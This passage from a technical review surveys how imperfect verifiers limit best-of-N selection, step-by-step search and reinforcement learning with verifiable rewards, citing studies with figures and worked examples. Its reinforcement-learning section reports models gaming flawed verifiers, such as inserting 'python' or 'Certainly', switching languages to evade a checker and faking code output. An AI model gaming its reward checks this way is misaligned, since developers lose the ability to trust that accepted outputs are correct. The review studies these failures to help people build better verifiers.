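|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| MATH-500, wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| MATH-500, average ceiling | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| GPQA, average ceiling | 56.9% | 63.8% |

On MATH-500, the panel accepted slightly more correct and wrong answers alike. Accuracy after selection changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of samples. On GPQA, the panel accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. Nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64. The benefit grows with the number of samples because more samples bring accuracy closer to the ceiling.

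According to Iyengar, extra calls raise the ceiling on a task with unlimited samples if and only if they lower f/t, the ratio of false to true acceptances. A rise in f is therefore not always harmful.

For example, suppose that 60% of wrong answers each convince a judge 75% of the time, and the other 40% each do so 5% of the time. A single call accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%. If every judge always accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest, the panel leaves t, the share of correct answers accepted, at 90%. At a solve rate of 0.4, the ceiling then falls from 56% to 50%. But if every correct answer convinces a judge 60% of the time, the large panel accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though the panel accepts more wrong answers.

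Extra judge calls also use compute that could generate more samples. Iyengar assumed that one call takes as much compute as one new answer and compared ways to divide a fixed budget between them. Always making nine calls per answer scored 1.7 points below the best choice on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Making one call per answer nearly matched the best choice on MATH-500 but scored 2.6 points below it on GPQA. A user therefore needs labeled examples to find out whether extra judge calls help more than extra samples.

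### Combining weak verifiers

A simple majority vote gives every judge the same weight, although some are much more accurate than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026; first released June 2025) describes Weaver, a system that gives more weight to better verifiers. Weaver combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges, and estimates each one's accuracy from very few marked answers.

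Weaver first converts every score into a vote to accept or reject and drops the least useful verifiers. It then looks at how often the others agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, then

probability that both accept = p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·f₁·f₂

where p is the solve rate and t and f are each verifier's acceptance rates. The left side is easy to measure, and marked answers to about 1% of the questions give an estimate of p. Each pair of verifiers supplies an equation of this kind, and each verifier's overall acceptance rate supplies another. With three or more verifiers, there are at least as many equations as unknown rates. Weaver finds the rates that fit best and uses them to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. It returns the answer with the highest probability.

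The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B with 100 answers per question. The two MMLU benchmarks contain exam questions on many subjects. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, answered each question once. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Single answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
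| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 84.1 | 94.9 | 96.0 | 92.2 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 74.4 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 86.0 |

Weaver's average of 87.7% slightly exceeds o3-mini's 86.7%. A weaker generator thus matched a single answer from a much stronger model, which Stroebl and colleagues had found impossible in many of their comparisons. The two results are compatible because the ceiling they found applied to one fixed set of tests, and a better verifier has a higher ceiling.

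The weights were important, since averaging the scores of ten highly rated reward models reached 69.1%, hardly better than the 68.4% for a single answer. The full set of verifiers needs far more compute than majority voting, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a model of 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute. They trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so it may do less well on new kinds of question.

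Adding verifiers brought smaller and smaller gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared mistakes on hard questions. Shared mistakes also distort Weaver's estimates. The equation above assumes that errors are independent, so if two judges often accept the same wrong answers, some of that agreement will be counted as accuracy. This does happen among the eight judges Iyengar took from Weaver's released data, where a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Weaver also did poorly on AIMO 2024, a very hard set of maths problems, because so few of the candidate answers were correct.

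Iyengar's results on the same release suggest that the benefit depends on the subject. The combined score described earlier, which did well on MATH-500 and poorly on GPQA, was Weaver's.

Iyengar reports an accuracy of about 43% on GPQA, far below the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for GPQA Diamond. Differences between the experiments could explain some of the gap. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, whereas Iyengar used 646 questions, and the answers came from Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.3. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe grouping questions by the share of their answers that were correct and fitting separate weights to each group. A user with new questions wouldn't know those shares, so results that depend on them would be hard to match in practice. Until someone runs both versions on the same answers, the MATH-500 result is the more reliable evidence, since the two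 studies agree on it.

### Improving the generator instead

The ceiling also depends on the solve rate, so a user can raise the ceiling by using compute to improve the generator. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B practises for each programming problem before attempting it. One copy of the model writes simpler related problems with solutions and tests, and another copy trains on them. The process never uses a verifier for the original problem.

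Yoshiyama and colleagues took competition programming problems from the sixth version of LiveCodeBench and kept those that the model solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. They compared verifiers of different strengths, using the benchmark's own tests and artificial verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. Without the extra training, drawing more samples improved accuracy among accepted programs mainly when the verifier was strong. The trained model did better than ordinary sampling with every verifier, and its lead grew as the verifier became weaker. With no verifier, training raised accuracy by 35 percentage points.

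The ceiling limits sampling from a fixed generator, but not every use of extra compute. The training has to be repeated for each problem, so it makes sense only for problems worth the extra compute. It also barely helped on problems the model had solved in 10% of attempts or fewer. With the strongest verifiers, ordinary sampling did slightly better than training on those problems, because the verifier could still pick out the rare correct program.

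## How accurate the verifier must be, and how this changes with scale and with harder selection

A verifier accurate enough for one generator may be too inaccurate for a better one. It may also fail when the batch grows, because selection then depends more on the few outputs with the highest scores.

### A limit from one error rate

Verifier disagreement, d, is the probability that the verifier misjudges an output from the generator. It can't give the exact accuracy after selection, but it does limit how many accepted outputs can be wrong. If the solve rate p is larger than d, then

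error share among accepted outputs ≤ d/(p + d)

This is a derivation rather than an experimental result. In the worst case, every misjudgement is a false acceptance, so the verifier accepts all the correct outputs, which make up a share p of the total, and wrong outputs that make up a share d. Replacing one false acceptance with a false rejection would remove one wrong and one correct output from the accepted set. This would lower the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, as long as most accepted outputs are correct.

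If p is smaller than d, there is no such limit, because the verifier could reject every correct output and accept only wrong ones.

| Solve rate | Highest error share, d = 0.01 | Highest error share, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | no limit |
| 0.05 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 5% |

With a disagreement rate of 1%, up to half of the accepted outputs can therefore be wrong when the generator solves 1% of attempts, but only about 2% can be wrong when it solves half of them. To guarantee that at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, the disagreement rate d must be no more than p/99, where p is the solve rate. This allows one misjudgement in 9,900 outputs at a solve rate of 1%, and one in 198 at a solve rate of 50%.

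A fixed disagreement d thus matters less as generators improve, but a low d is also easier to achieve with a strong generator. If the generator is right with probability p, a verifier that accepts everything has d = 1 − p, which is only 5% when p is 95%. The bound guarantees fewer errors than a single sample only if d is below 1 − p.

Users also have to measure the disagreement d again for each new generator, and d can barely change even when selection becomes much less useful. In the earlier example based on the results of Zhou and colleagues, the better generator's errors were harder to detect, and the gain from selection fell from 25 points to 2 while d rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. The bound helps users decide how far to trust an accepted output, but not whether selection is worth the compute.

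### Scores, graded quality and rare answers

Many verifiers give scores instead of verdicts, and many tasks have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives limits that cover these cases too. It measures the verifier by its reward-model error, ε², the average squared difference between the verifier's score and the true quality of the generator's outputs. If score and quality can only be 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 for each misjudgement and 0 for each correct verdict, so ε² equals d.

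Huang and colleagues then compare selection with a target, a better distribution of answers that the user would like to match. Their coverage coefficient, C, which is different from coverage, measures how far the target is from what the generator usually produces. To calculate it, they divide each output's probability under the target by its probability under the generator, then average this ratio over outputs drawn from the target. If the target is the generator's distribution restricted to correct outputs, each correct output becomes 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p.

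They proved that for any method that works from samples and scores, there is a case in which the average quality of its answers falls short of the target's by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

The proof requires C to be at least 16. When the target consists only of correct outputs, the proof therefore applies to tasks that the generator solves at most 1 time in 16, or about 6%.

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.0001, the shortfall is at least 0.025. This is compatible with the earlier bound, which allows an error share of only 0.01 when p = 0.01 and d = 0.0001, because Huang and colleagues describe the hardest case for a given C and ε², and that case need not involve simple verdicts on right and wrong answers. For example, if 1% of answers are better than the rest by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the verifier scores every answer as if it were ordinary, the squared error averages only 0.0001. But a system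 that can't recognize the better answers loses almost 0.1.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues proved that once N is large enough compared with C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

where R is the highest possible score. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term rises, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the verifier badly overrates. The best N balances the two.

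Even with the best N, best-of-N can fall short by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method falls short by an amount proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01, these shortfalls are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. This weakness mostly disappears when answers are simply right or wrong. Every correct output is then 1/p times as likely under the target as under the model, and Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible result when no output has a much higher ratio than the average.

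### Why a larger batch can lower accuracy

Overoptimisation means selecting so hard on a verifier's score that true quality falls while the score rises. A very small flaw in the verifier can cause it. Suppose a generator solves a task 30% of the time, and the verifier ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, except that one answer in a thousand is wrong but gets the highest score. The table shows the calculated accuracy of best-of-N.

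| Samples | Chance that the batch contains an overrated answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

A test on a few hundred outputs would probably miss this flaw. It has little effect when the verifier selects from ten samples, but it determines nearly every result when there are 5,000. In general, best-of-N can return a particular output up to N times as often as the generator produces it.

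To prevent overoptimisation, Huang and colleagues designed a method that limits how much more likely selection can make any answer. They call it pessimistic because it treats very high scores on rare answers with suspicion. It works in three steps:

1. The system draws N answers and scores them.
2. It finds a cut-off, λ. Answers that score below λ get a weight of 0, and the others get a weight of (score − λ)/β, where β is a setting that the user chooses. The system sets λ so that the average weight is 1.
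3. It goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

An answer's weight can't rise much above R/β, however high the answer scores. In the example, suppose the overrated answers score 1, the correct ones 0.9 and the rest 0. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.57, which gives the overrated answers a weight of 4.3 and the correct ones 3.3. Accuracy approaches 99.6% as the number of samples grows, and stays there.

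Huang and colleagues proved that, with the right β, this method matches their lower bound up to a constant factor and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The right β depends on C and ε, which users rarely know, so they have to tune β on answers whose quality they can check.

### Overoptimisation in practice

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K. They generated 20,000 answers to each question with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, and resampled from these. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer, in per cent, with N at 8,192. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.

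| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first. As N increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average score of the chosen answers kept rising. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did about as well as the pessimistic method. Better verifiers therefore seem to allow much harder selection, although the four reward models differ in training as well as size. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but kept N fixed for best-of-N.

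In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that squared error is the wrong measure of a verifier's accuracy. Doubling all of a verifier's scores changes its squared error but not which answer it ranks highest. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so there may be no true numerical quality to compare the scores with.

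Sriraman and Block use two other measures. The pairwise error is how often the verifier and the true preference disagree about which of two answers is better. The win rate is how often the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the generator. Both measures count a tie as half. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

Their result agrees with the simple bound for right and wrong answers. When the target is correct outputs only, N needs to be somewhat larger than 1/p, and the shortfall is then roughly the pairwise error divided by p, ignoring logarithms. With yes-or-no verdicts, the pairwise error is never larger than d. If the solve rate is ten times as high, the verifier can therefore make about ten times as many mistakes for the same shortfall.

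Sriraman and Block agree with Huang and colleagues that too large an N does harm, and they propose a simpler remedy. The system ranks the answers by score and returns a random one from the top 1/M, with M fixed so that drawing more samples doesn't make selection stricter. In the example with the overrated answers, choosing at random from the top quarter gives an accuracy of about 99.6% in a large batch, because overrated answers make up only 0.4% of that quarter. Sriraman and Block also proved that the pessimistic method can do much worse than theirs when measured by win rate.

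The disagreement matters most for tasks such as writing, where quality varies by degree. When answers are either right or wrong, average quality and win rate are equivalent, and both papers support best-of-N with a moderate N.

Each remedy restricts how far selection can move from the generator's usual outputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) measures how far selection falls short of the best result the restriction allows, and how this shortfall changes as the restriction loosens. At first the shortfall grows, because the best allowed result improves faster than the result of selection. It can then shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally it levels off. In this last stage, the paper's result for a system that samples until the verifier accepts an answer is equivalent to the formula for relative gain given earlier.

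### Why small batches don't predict large ones

A verifier that gives scores has a different pair of acceptance rates, t and f, at each pass mark. Plotting t against f for every mark produces the ROC curve. Marks that accept nearly everything are at the top right, and strict marks are at the bottom left. Dorner and colleagues proved that for a single question, the solve rate and this curve fully determine the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N, however many samples the system draws.

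Different parts of the curve matter at different amounts of compute. With few samples, accuracy depends on the lenient end, where the verifier only has to reject obviously bad answers. With many samples, it depends on the strict end, where the verifier has to separate correct answers from the most convincing wrong ones. If k is the slope of the curve at the bottom left, accuracy approaches

kp/(kp + 1 − p)

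This has the same form as the ceiling for a fixed pass mark, with k in place of t/f. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy can reach 1.

Two verifiers that look identical in a small test can therefore differ greatly in a large one. The table shows a calculated example with a solve rate of 0.3.

| Verifier | Pass mark | t | f | Average samples needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
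| A | lenient | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| A | strict | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 0.46 |
| B | lenient | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| B | strict | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.93 |

Both verifiers reject the same half of the wrong answers at the lenient threshold. Verifier A scores the other half as highly as correct answers, so a stricter threshold uses more samples without improving accuracy. Verifier B gives its highest scores almost only to correct answers, so raising the threshold does improve its accuracy.

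Dorner and colleagues proved that the accuracy measured up to a given number of samples is compatible with almost any accuracy at larger numbers. Without further assumptions, accuracy could eventually fall to 0 or rise to 1. If higher verifier scores are always at least as good a sign of correctness as lower ones, accuracy can't fall, but it could still stop improving immediately or rise to 1.

When answers are either right or wrong, overoptimisation requires a curve that bends upwards somewhere, which means that some higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than some lower-scoring ones. In the example with the overrated answers, the curve is flat at the strict end because the highest scores all go to wrong answers. A verifier that gives only yes-or-no verdicts can't cause overoptimisation if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

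The same results show that going from one sample to the best of two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where p is the accuracy of a single sample and A is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Kwok and colleagues raised this kind of ranking accuracy for their agent verifier by using finer scores, repeating the evaluation and splitting the judgement into separate criteria. But A is an average over all pairs of answers, so it barely reflects the rare, highly rated errors that matter when selecting from thousands of answers.

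Dorner and colleagues saw the difference between small and large batches in real data. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer GSM8K questions and used two larger models from the same family, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, as verifiers. Each verifier marked every answer five times, and the answer's score was the average of those marks. The verifiers did equally well when the system used little compute, but a clear gap appeared as it used more. A researcher who tests only a few samples per question could therefore wrongly conclude that a larger verifier isn't worth the extra compute.

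If the curve never bends upwards, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, because it can stop early when it finds a good answer. In the paper's tests, this advantage disappeared at higher compute, as the theory predicts.

### When the verifier judges every step

Some systems check partial solutions, drop the unpromising ones and continue the rest. This saves compute on hard problems, but it gives the verifier many more chances to drop a good solution. If the verifier keeps a good partial solution 99% of the time at each step, the solution survives ten steps 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. For it to survive 100 steps 90% of the time, the verifier can wrongly drop it at only about one step in a thousand. Longer tasks therefore need more accurate step-by-step verifiers.

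*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested this approach with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. At each step, the system generated eight continuations of every partial solution it was following, scored them all and kept the best. One kind of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer. The other, a process reward model, judged whether each step was correct. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which counts a method as successful if any of its finished solutions is correct.

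The search helped most when it produced a single solution. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led ordinary sampling by over 20 percentage points with one solution, but it was behind with 16 and about 5 points behind with 32. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between search and ordinary sampling for DeepSeekMath on the harder MATH problems. In the last row, the generator and verifiers were trained without level 5 problems.

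| Difficulty | Value estimates, 1 solution | Value estimates, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses tended to be largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, the ones search is supposed to help with. The comparison favors search by counting only finished solutions, not the extra continuations that search generates and discards. But it also favors ordinary sampling, because it ignores that a user who draws 32 complete solutions still has to pick the right one.

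Yu and colleagues looked for where the search failed by completing partial solutions many times and checking whether they could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures with the value estimates, the system had at least one promising partial solution at some step but discarded every one. Generating more continuations didn't solve this. At the first step, it gave more problems a promising start, but the verifier's success in keeping one barely improved and sometimes fell.

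*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how small errors build up. In one example, a generator writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the task is to sample evenly from the strings that contain no *c*. An ideal verifier would make *a* and *b* equally likely at every step. If the verifier instead overrates by 10% every partial string that ends in *a*, the system picks *a* about 52.4% of the time.

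Over 100 letters, that adds only two or three extra a's, a smaller difference than chance often produces. Over 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, nearly five times the typical chance variation, so the results look almost nothing like a fair sample. Every string still satisfies the rule, so the error affects only the balance of letters. The same build-up can reduce correctness when the verifier's errors favour bad steps.

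In another example, the verifier's estimates are right but arrive one step late. They don't help in choosing the next step, so the system does no better than without a verifier. They do show whether the previous step was good, so a system that could go back could use them.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, VGB, that sometimes erases its latest step. At each point it randomly adds or removes a step, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the verifier's estimates. If the verifier overrates a partial answer, VGB reaches it too often but also has more opportunities to leave it. With suitable probabilities these effects cancel, so in the long run the mix of finished answers depends only on the generator and those answers' scores.

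For a broad class of verifier errors, VGB's results provably don't get worse as answers get longer. VGB also beat simpler step-by-step methods at generating correctly nested brackets and Python test cases. However, it takes extra steps and still needs an accurate judgement of the finished answer.

### Training as prolonged selection

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer has a model answer many questions, has a verifier judge the answers, and adjusts the model to make accepted answers more likely. Dorner and colleagues proved that this is closely related to rejection sampling, which means sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. If training succeeds fully and nothing holds the model close to its starting point, the trained model in the limit produces the same mix of answers as rejection sampling.

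Random verifier errors do less harm to training than to selection. In Hou's experiment, reversing 30% of a perfect grader's verdicts removed most of the benefit of selection, because each choice depended on only a few verdicts. Training averages over many verdicts. If the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones and its mistakes are random, correct answers earn more reward on average, and the model still learns to produce them. One earlier study reported little harm to training from reversing up to 40% of verdicts.

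Real verifiers make systematic errors, and these don't average out. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added particular flaws to the verifier and tracked the models' true accuracy.

| Flaw in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
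|---|---|
| Random mistakes | slower training, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | slower training, similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | stuck at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | stuck at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | fell almost to zero |

False rejections did little lasting damage. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, the models eventually found ways to earn rewards. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language.

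False acceptances were more harmful because the models learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right number, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the model had little left to learn from. The Qwen-1.5 models that trained repeatedly on solutions they had accepted themselves had a similar problem.

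The two trigger words had different effects because a model that learned to begin with "Certainly" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly, while one that learned to use "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output. In further tests, common triggers led to collapse when answers containing them were less accurate than average at the start of training, and to a plateau when those answers were more accurate.

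The initial false acceptance rate didn't predict the outcome. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier stricter by having it accept near misses only on one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because it led them to err consistently in one direction. A user who measures d before training can't rely on that figure afterwards.

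Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the error share among accepted answers grows during training. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. For each group of answers, they calculate the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly make the group more likely. If G is this change for correct answers, H for wrong but accepted ones, N for rejected ones, and q is the current error share, then q grows when

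(H − G) · (G − N) + q × |H − G|² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with the error share, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases. In a simplified model, correctness improved throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell from the beginning.

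Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record can't show whether any accepted answers were wrong. The questions, answers, verdicts and model parameters would look the same either way, so detecting accepted errors requires information from outside the verifier.

They demonstrated this with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint in which only those two were right. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

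Moya and colleagues then audited accepted answers with an accurate check during training. They used the results to make accepted errors less likely, and adjusted the correction so that it didn't slow the rise in acceptance. Auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter brought it to 95.2%.

Egashira and colleagues had similar success using a perfect verifier occasionally. Using it at one training step in ten was enough to overcome most of the harm from the flaws that had caused a plateau. For the flaw that had caused a collapse, this only slowed the decline, and preventing the decline required a perfect verifier at every second step. In most cases, the flawed verifier's false acceptance rate still rose to 1, because the models kept the behaviour that triggered false acceptances and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

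## Which kinds of output a verifier can select for

A verifier can check a property accurately and still select the wrong output, because that property may not be what the user wanted. How often this happens depends on the kind of output. Larger models help a lot with some kinds and hardly at all with others.

### How the accepted class and the intended class come apart

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a customer list by surname, and the verifier runs each candidate on a few sample lists. A wrong program may pass these tests. Many programs sort capital letters before lowercase ones, so they put "adams" after "Zhang", but they still pass if every name in the tests starts with a capital.

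The tests may also reject a correct program, such as one that puts the names in the right order but adds a space at the end of each line. If the request omits something the user wanted, such as keeping customers with the same surname in the order they joined, tests based on the request won't check for it.

Accepting wrong programs raises f, and rejecting correct ones lowers t. If the request leaves out something the user wants, neither rate changes when researchers judge programs against the request, as benchmarks do, but the user still notices the omission. Suppose 70% of the generator's programs that satisfy the request also do what the user had in mind. Selection with a perfect verifier can then reach 100% on the benchmark but only 70% for the user. Stricter tests of the same request won't close that gap. A more capable generator might, because it is more likely to guess what the user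 left out or ask about it.

When a verifier rejects some correct outputs, this usually only means drawing more samples, but it can block a generator completely. If the generator adds the extra space every time, t is zero and no amount of sampling will produce a correct program that the verifier accepts.

### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof. This reliability matters most on very hard problems, where correct attempts are rare. Suppose one attempt in a million is correct and the verifier accepts every correct attempt. For 99% of the accepted attempts to be correct, it can accept only about one in 100 million wrong attempts. None of the language-model judges or reward models described so far comes close to that rate.

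The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people intended. Every candidate then proves the same unintended statement, so drawing more candidates doesn't help, and agreement among them doesn't reveal the error.

A result from September 2026 illustrates this. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Under the official formulation, proving any one of four statements settles the problem. Statements A and B are that no breakdown can happen, and C and D are that one can.

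According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave these statements to separate groups of AI agents. After about 88 hours, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved statements C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound.

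Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. People must still confirm that this statement is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. Nobody in the coverage disputes that the two are equivalent, but there is disagreement about whether statement C, which allows an outside force, was the question people cared about.

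Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, wrote that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the outside force the crux, and another article in Scientific American called it an often-ignored piece of the problem. The theorem is proved either way, but the official wording allows an answer that some readers of the problem did not have in mind, just as a set of tests can accept a program that the person who wrote the tests did not intend.

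The wording does exclude some unwanted answers. It requires the outside force to be smooth, so a solver can't create infinite speed simply by applying infinite force. Quanta Magazine describes a 2023 result in which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa produced a breakdown in a related set of equations with a messier force, which didn't meet the official conditions.

Mathematicians closed the gap by proving a different statement. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reported AI-assisted proofs of a breakdown with no outside force for both the Navier–Stokes equations and the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. A stricter check of the September proof could not have produced that result, because the proof was already valid.

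A proof checker also doesn't test whether anyone can understand the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians behind the November results, had a Lean-checked proof about the Euler equations by August. He described the first version that a language model wrote as "the most horrendous I have ever read". That proof is in the intended class for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to learn why.

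Lean's verdicts are already reliable, so more capable models don't improve them. Such models do raise the chance that some attempt is correct, and they can translate informal arguments into Lean, so fewer correct proofs go unchecked merely because nobody has formalized them. They may also write more of the formal statements, which would make the main risk a statement that doesn't express the intended claim, an error Lean doesn't check for.

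### Puzzles

Checking a completed Sudoku looks much easier than solving one. In the 4-by-4 version, each row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4, so a checker has to inspect 12 groups and confirm that the starting numbers haven't changed. Song and colleagues gave models 288 of these puzzles, each with one solution, and had them reason in writing when both solving and checking. The table shows the results for the Qwen-2 family.

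| Parameters | Solve rate | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 | −0.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 | −0.6% |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 | 0.0% |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 | 20.8% |

Selection raised the accuracy of the family's largest model from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not improve the smaller ones. Outside this family, only Qwen-1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are similar in size to that largest model, improved much.

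The low solve rates of the small models can't fully explain this, and these models were evidently poor at checking too. The formula for relative gain implies that the 72B model accepted correct grids about four times as often as wrong ones, if the ratio was the same for every puzzle. With that ratio, the 7B model would have gained about 6 points.

In computer science, Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check, but that claim describes how the work grows with the size of the grid for a program that makes no mistakes. A language model checking a small grid in words can make a mistake on any of the 12 groups. If it judges each group correctly 90% of the time, it finds no fault in a correct grid only 28% of the time. At 99% per group, that rises to 89%. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore turn a useless checker into a good one, which would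 fit the sudden jump at 72 billion parameters.

Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku takes some reasoning and planning, and that most models had probably seen people check maths during training but not Sudoku. They describe this as an explanation after the fact. It would explain why small models gained a little on school maths and nothing on Sudoku, and why the 72B model, whose estimated ratio on school maths was only about 1.2, did so much better on the puzzles.

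If a puzzle has explicit rules, a few lines of code can replace a language model as the verifier. The code can check each answer without error, so selection solves every puzzle for which the generator produced at least one correct answer. The verifier's scale matters only when the user can't write the rules down.

### Facts

A model can't check a factual answer by applying rules. Song and colleagues tested the Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using the multiple-choice check. The solve rate rose from 13.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 41.5% at 72 billion, but the gain from selection stayed below one point at every size and was sometimes slightly negative. They argue that a model can answer a trivia question only if it learned the fact in training, and that it needs the same fact to check an answer.

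*The Future of Facts*, from May 2026, complicates that explanation. The study used eight open models and 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to show that models can recognize a fact before they can state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the invented ones, but their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

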